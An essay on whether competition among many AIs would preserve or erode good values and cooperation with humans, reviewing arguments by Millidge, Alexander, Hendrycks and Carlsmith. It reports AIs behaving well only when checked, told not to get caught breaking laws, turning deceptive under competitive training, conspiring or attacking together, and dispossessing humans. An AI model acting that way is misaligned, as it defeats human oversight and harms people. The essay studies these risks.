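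AIs might remember bad behaviour better than people do, because they could keep complete records. Someone who behaved badly sixty years ago often benefits from others having forgotten it. An AI that expected to run indefinitely would also have no final round in which to cheat safely. But a reputation helps only if a cheat can't escape it. If one of the farmers could cheat, vanish and return under a new name to a neighbour who trusted him, he would gain 5 every year instead of 3, so he would cheat however patient he was. AIs could change names much more easily than a farmer could, and they could also send out disposable copies, so they would need a reliable way to tell who was responsible for what.

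AIs could also communicate much better than people do. Millidge points out that people have to put their thoughts into words, while AIs might pass their internal states directly to one another. This would be easiest for copies of the same model, since competing models from different companies might represent the same idea differently. Fast communication would also help AIs conspire against others.

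The last condition, limited computation, would no longer hold if AIs could always work out when cheating was safe. This would be hardest to work out when their rivals were equally capable.

Of these conditions, equal power, gains from trade, reputation and communication make cooperation worthwhile. The risk of cheating and the limits on computation give agents a reason to rely on values when they cooperate. AIs may eventually remember and communicate far better than people do, but they may also be much better at detecting cheats and calculating their own advantage. They could then cooperate more than people ever have, with less need for anything like honesty or affection.

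### Why competition might preserve variety

Millidge argues that competition wouldn't leave only one ruthless type of AI, because frequency-dependent selection puts common types at a disadvantage. The same effect helps stop any one species of plankton from taking over.

One species of fish in Lake Tanganyika eats scales that it tears from the sides of other fish. Some of these scale-eaters have mouths that twist to the left and others to the right, so each attacks mostly from one side. When left-sided attackers are common, their prey learn to guard that side, and right-sided attackers eat better. Michio Hori reported in 1993 that the proportions fluctuated around half and half. Something similar could happen with AIs. If most companies used the same model, hackers would concentrate on its weaknesses, and a company with a different model would be safer.

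But variety can include aggressive types. In a game that the biologist John Maynard Smith helped to develop, animals compete in pairs for food worth 4. "Hawks" always fight, and "doves" retreat if attacked. Two doves get 2 each on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets all 4 and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, one wins 4 and the other suffers an injury worth −10, so each averages −3. If *p* is the share of hawks in the population, the average results are

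hawk: 4 − 7*p*

dove: 2 − 2*p*

Hawks and doves do equally well when *p*, the proportion of hawks, is 0.4. Hawks do better below that proportion and doves do better above it, so the population settles at 40 per cent hawks. Both types survive, but a dove in this game is merely cautious and needn't care about others.

The result also depends on how much a fight hurts the loser. If an injury reduced the loser's payoff by only 4, hawks would do better than doves in any mix of the two, and would take over. An AI with backups might lose very little when a rival destroyed one of its copies, so the risk of losing a fight might deter AIs less than it deters animals.

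In other cases, being common is an advantage. Birds learn to avoid the wing patterns of common poisonous butterflies but attack butterflies with unfamiliar ones, which keeps the butterflies in an area looking alike. A popular AI could benefit similarly if other companies designed their software to work with it. Frequency-dependent selection could therefore push AIs towards variety or uniformity, but neither would guarantee that the AIs were kind.

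### Why competition might destroy values

The fear that Millidge answers comes largely from Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and produces a result that almost nobody wants.

In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend much of their time making art. When their numbers grow and food runs short, some give up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of them starve. After some generations no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out, yet the population is no larger than before and every rat is still hungry. He finds the same pattern in arms races and in companies that cut wages because their rivals do. Whenever somebody can gain an advantage by sacrificing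 something valuable, everyone else has to make the same sacrifice or lose.

The example assumes that art does nothing to help rats survive. If concerts helped rats trust each other and share food, the rats that held them might outcompete the rest. Alexander and Millidge can therefore both be right about different values. For example, competition might preserve honesty between trading partners but destroy concern for those who have nothing to trade.

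*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness could still triumph if they were only 95 per cent selfish. This is reasonable for people, many of whom will accept a small loss to keep an agreement or punish a cheat. Whether it applies to AIs depends on whether competition would leave them even slightly unselfish.

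An experiment with language models supports Alexander's fear. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| What the models competed for | Gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

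This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. But the models were competing for an audience's approval, and the reported results don't suggest that the audience could expose a lie or remember who had told it. The experiment therefore shows that competition can have this effect when memory and reputation are weak, which is also consistent with Millidge's account.

### Natural selection among AIs

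The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues more generally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

Natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs can easily meet all three requirements, since developers make many different models, base new ones on old ones and drop those that sell badly. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an AI to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it.

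Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AIs never to break the law while less careful ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The less restricted AIs have more options, so they tend to do better. If the two kinds start equally common and the less restricted kind makes 10 per cent more copies in each round, it makes up 87 per cent of all AIs after 20 rounds. But if people catch and delete more than about 9 per cent of the less restricted AIs in every round, the law-abiding kind spreads instead. The second premise therefore depends on how well people can detect bad behaviour and whether they are willing to act on it.

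People have made dogs much friendlier than wolves by choosing which ones breed, and they could try to select for friendliness in AIs too. Hendrycks replies that buyers can select only for what they can see. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI that behaved well only when people were checking could spread in the same way. Hendrycks also expects competing companies and armies to give AIs more freedom and less supervision, since those that refuse may fall behind.

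Hendrycks and Millidge disagree less than they first appear to. Hendrycks accepts that AIs might return one another's favours, because this could benefit them. His main claim is that they would have little reason to cooperate with people in the same way. He goes further in suggesting that AIs able to edit their own values might come to value their own spread above everything else, and that AIs with other priorities would then lose to them.

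### Could good values keep up?

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked whether good values would be at a disadvantage even if people learned to give AIs any values they liked. He separates work from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard to protect her children doesn't need to be good at fighting, because the guard does the work and her love for the children directs it. He argues that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AIs, but that human values might still compete if AIs worked to advance them.

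He then distinguishes two problems that he thinks Alexander treats as one. In an arms race, both countries would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both gain from an enforceable treaty. Better technology might make such treaties easier. A different problem arises if one side's values help it win, because that side then has no reason to agree to stop.

Whether good values have such a disadvantage depends on what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for others. For example, an AI that wants people to be happy can build the same factories, make the same alliances and save the same share of its income as an AI that wants paperclips. The two need to differ only at the end, in what they spend their wealth on. If the assumption is true, agents with good values that start with half the world's resources should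 end up with about half.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" AI, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn everything there to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. An AI that wanted to use the galaxy for people, or even for paperclips, couldn't copy this strategy without destroying the resources it needed. It couldn't make a treaty with the locusts either, because burning galaxies is part of what they want.

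A small difference in growth rates can have a large effect over a long time. Suppose locust-like AIs start with 1 per cent of all resources and grow by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 9 per cent. The locusts hold about half of all resources after 500 years and about 99 per cent after 1,000. If the others grow more slowly only because they spend some of their income on art, they can match the locusts' growth by postponing the art, but those who care about living people can't postpone feeding them for 500 years.

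Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- An agent with good values may refuse to lie or steal.
- The most successful strategy may involve so much suffering that a good agent won't use it.
- Good agents may have to protect fragile human bodies, which gives their enemies an easy target.
- Bad values may be easier to persuade others to accept.
- Agents that stop to think about what is right may lose to agents that don't.

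How much the locusts could take depends partly on whether a settled region of space is easier to defend than to conquer. If it is, good agents could keep whatever they reached first. One commenter on the talk thought this about 80 per cent likely, and estimated that leaving locust-like AIs unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was less willing to rely on confident claims about wars in space.

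Carlsmith also considers what a locust world would be like. Locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals, so if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. They might also keep learning, cooperate with each other and develop many different ways to live. He is more doubtful that they would be kind, since being nice to the weak seems to bring no advantage. He thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be really bad, which is reason enough for people not to simply let it happen.

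### Whether selection would still change values

Competition might instead leave values unchanged. Once AIs could build successors that shared their values exactly, each could do whatever competition required and still pass on its original goals. An AI that loved music would act just like a ruthless one until the competition was over. The strategy-stealing assumption would then hold, and the initial mixture of values would last.

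This requires AIs to be able to check their successors without losing much by doing so. Suppose a careful AI checks every copy and grows by 8 per cent per generation. A careless one skips the checks and grows by 10 per cent, but some of its copies have different values. If 1 per cent of them do, the copies that share its values still grow by about 8.9 per cent, so its values spread faster than the careful AI's. If 3 per cent do, those copies grow by only 6.7 per cent and the careful AI wins. Competition would then favour some carelessness, and values would keep changing as long as perfect copying took much effort. An AI that was happy for its successors to want almost anything would have the greatest advantage, since it would have no reason to check them.

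If competition didn't shape AIs' values, this would undermine Millidge's hope as much as Alexander's fear, because competition could neither produce kindness in AIs that lacked it nor destroy it in those that had it. The values that developers gave the first generation would then determine most of what followed.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

The most serious objection to Millidge's hopeful view is that even if competition made AIs fair, loyal and affectionate towards one another, they might not treat people the same way. Several commenters on his talk raised this objection, and one pointed to what humans have done to other species. The systems of trust and law that people have built among themselves have also helped them run slaughterhouses more efficiently.

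The six conditions that Millidge lists could all hold between AIs and still fail between AIs and people, as the table shows.

| Condition | What could go wrong between AIs and people |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | AIs together could defeat people or do without them |
| Gains from trade | The land and energy that people use could be worth more to AIs than anything people can sell |
| A need to prevent cheating | People might be too easy to control for AIs to need their honesty |
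| Memory and reputation | An AI that cheated people might keep its good name among other AIs |
| Communication | People might take days to answer a message that an AI could answer in a second |
| Limited computation | AIs might predict people well enough to know when cheating them was safe |

Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion by examining the processes that made humans cooperative. Returning favours gives AIs a reason to help people only while people have something to offer. Favouring relatives would lead AIs to favour other AIs. Competition between groups rewards loyalty within a group, but a group of only AIs would probably beat one that also had to support people.

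AIs that cooperated well could seem like a single agent to outsiders. One commenter suggested that people would be like a wild animal that wanders into a town and finds everyone acting together to remove it. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had acted together in the July attack on Hugging Face. Their cooperation is very weak evidence of what they value, because agents can work together on a task without caring about one another or anyone else.

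One reason AIs might include people anyway is reputation. People often distrust a man who kicks his dog, even if he has never hurt a person, because they suspect he could be cruel to them too. For the same reason, AIs might distrust a partner that had betrayed humans. This would protect people less if AIs could inspect each other closely enough to see that a partner would betray only humans.

The other reason is insurance. An AI that is powerful today might expect newer models to surpass it, and so might support a rule that the strong must leave the weak alone. For people to benefit, the rule would have to cover them as well as outdated AIs. But Hendrycks notes that when people imagine designing a society without knowing who they will be in it, they rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow.

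Some commenters also doubted that a society of friendly AIs would be worth having without people in it. One compared the AIs to companies, which keep agreements and protect their reputations, but which the commenter didn't value for their own sake. A world containing only companies would be dead, and so would a world containing only AIs, unless the AIs could feel something.

### What people could do about it

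Millidge admits he has no good answers for a many-AI world, but one of his tentative suggestions is to make as many AIs as possible well disposed towards people. A few people might still build dangerous AIs, but the well-disposed majority would have good reason to join forces against them, as foragers did against a would-be ruler.

Good AIs could keep bad ones in check only if they remained stronger than all the bad ones combined, which they wouldn't if good values slowed them down. The AIs would also have to fail independently. Suppose each of 100 AIs has a 10 per cent chance of being secretly hostile. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least half are hostile is far below one in a billion. If all 100 are copies of one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that every one is hostile. A large number of well-behaved AIs offers much less protection if they all come from the same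 training.

Millidge also suggests that developers could give AIs different values as long as these overlapped in ways that were good for people. Suppose one AI cares mostly about human health, another about human freedom and a third about human culture. All three would oppose killing everyone, because health, freedom and culture all require living people. But only one would insist on freedom, and it might trade some of that away for something else. The overlap would have to include everything essential to people, and AIs with none of these values would have to remain too weak to overrule the rest.

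His most speculative proposal is to connect human brains to computers so that people could take part in the AIs' society directly. Faster communication would help only if a human brain contributed something the AIs couldn't easily produce themselves. Otherwise a connected person would still be the slowest member of the group, and the AIs would gain by leaving that person out.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has reason to disable the other first. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, which would give both sides something to lose from a war. Salib and Goldstein think that merely protecting AIs from needless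 harm, as the law protects some animals, would do little to prevent one.

Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI gives up 2 designs for every repair it does, so doing 5 repairs would mean making 10 fewer designs. If it trades the person 5 designs for 5 repairs instead, it ends up with 5 more designs than if it had done the repairs itself, and the person gets 5 designs instead of 1.

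This makes trading with the person better for the AI than ignoring them, but not always better than robbing them. If the AI could produce 20 more designs with the land and electricity the person uses in that hour, it would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Legal rights could prevent this only if courts could punish the AI, or if other AIs defended the same property laws because they relied on them too. The proposal therefore looks most promising while humans and AIs have comparable power. It might also help make the transition less violent, and AIs that developed under such laws might keep them out of habit or because changing them would be risky. But AIs that controlled the courts could remove people's legal protections while keeping their own.

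Hendrycks suggests that AIs and people could form a "Leviathan", named after the ruler in Hobbes's book, to restrain any AI that tried to dominate the rest. It would be a form of reverse dominance, so it could work only while no single AI was stronger than all the other members combined. The AIs would also need goals different enough that they wouldn't conspire against people, and people would have to remain useful to the Leviathan. Hendrycks thinks designers might arrange this by building AIs that couldn't function properly unless people were doing well, though he expects competition to favour AIs that escaped this dependence.

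None of these arrangements would satisfy a locust-like AI, which has nothing to gain from peace except time to grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require preventing such AIs from arising, or at least from becoming powerful. This might mean limiting who can build AIs, settle space or accumulate weapons. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a supreme power that would protect human values from competition altogether.

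Carlsmith is wary of the control this would involve. The people or AIs in charge could become tyrants, or could stop others from learning and experimenting for fear of what might develop. They would also have to predict which new values were dangerous before anyone knew much about them. An authority able to permanently stop every locust-like AI would be a singleton or close to one, and competition could no longer correct its mistakes.
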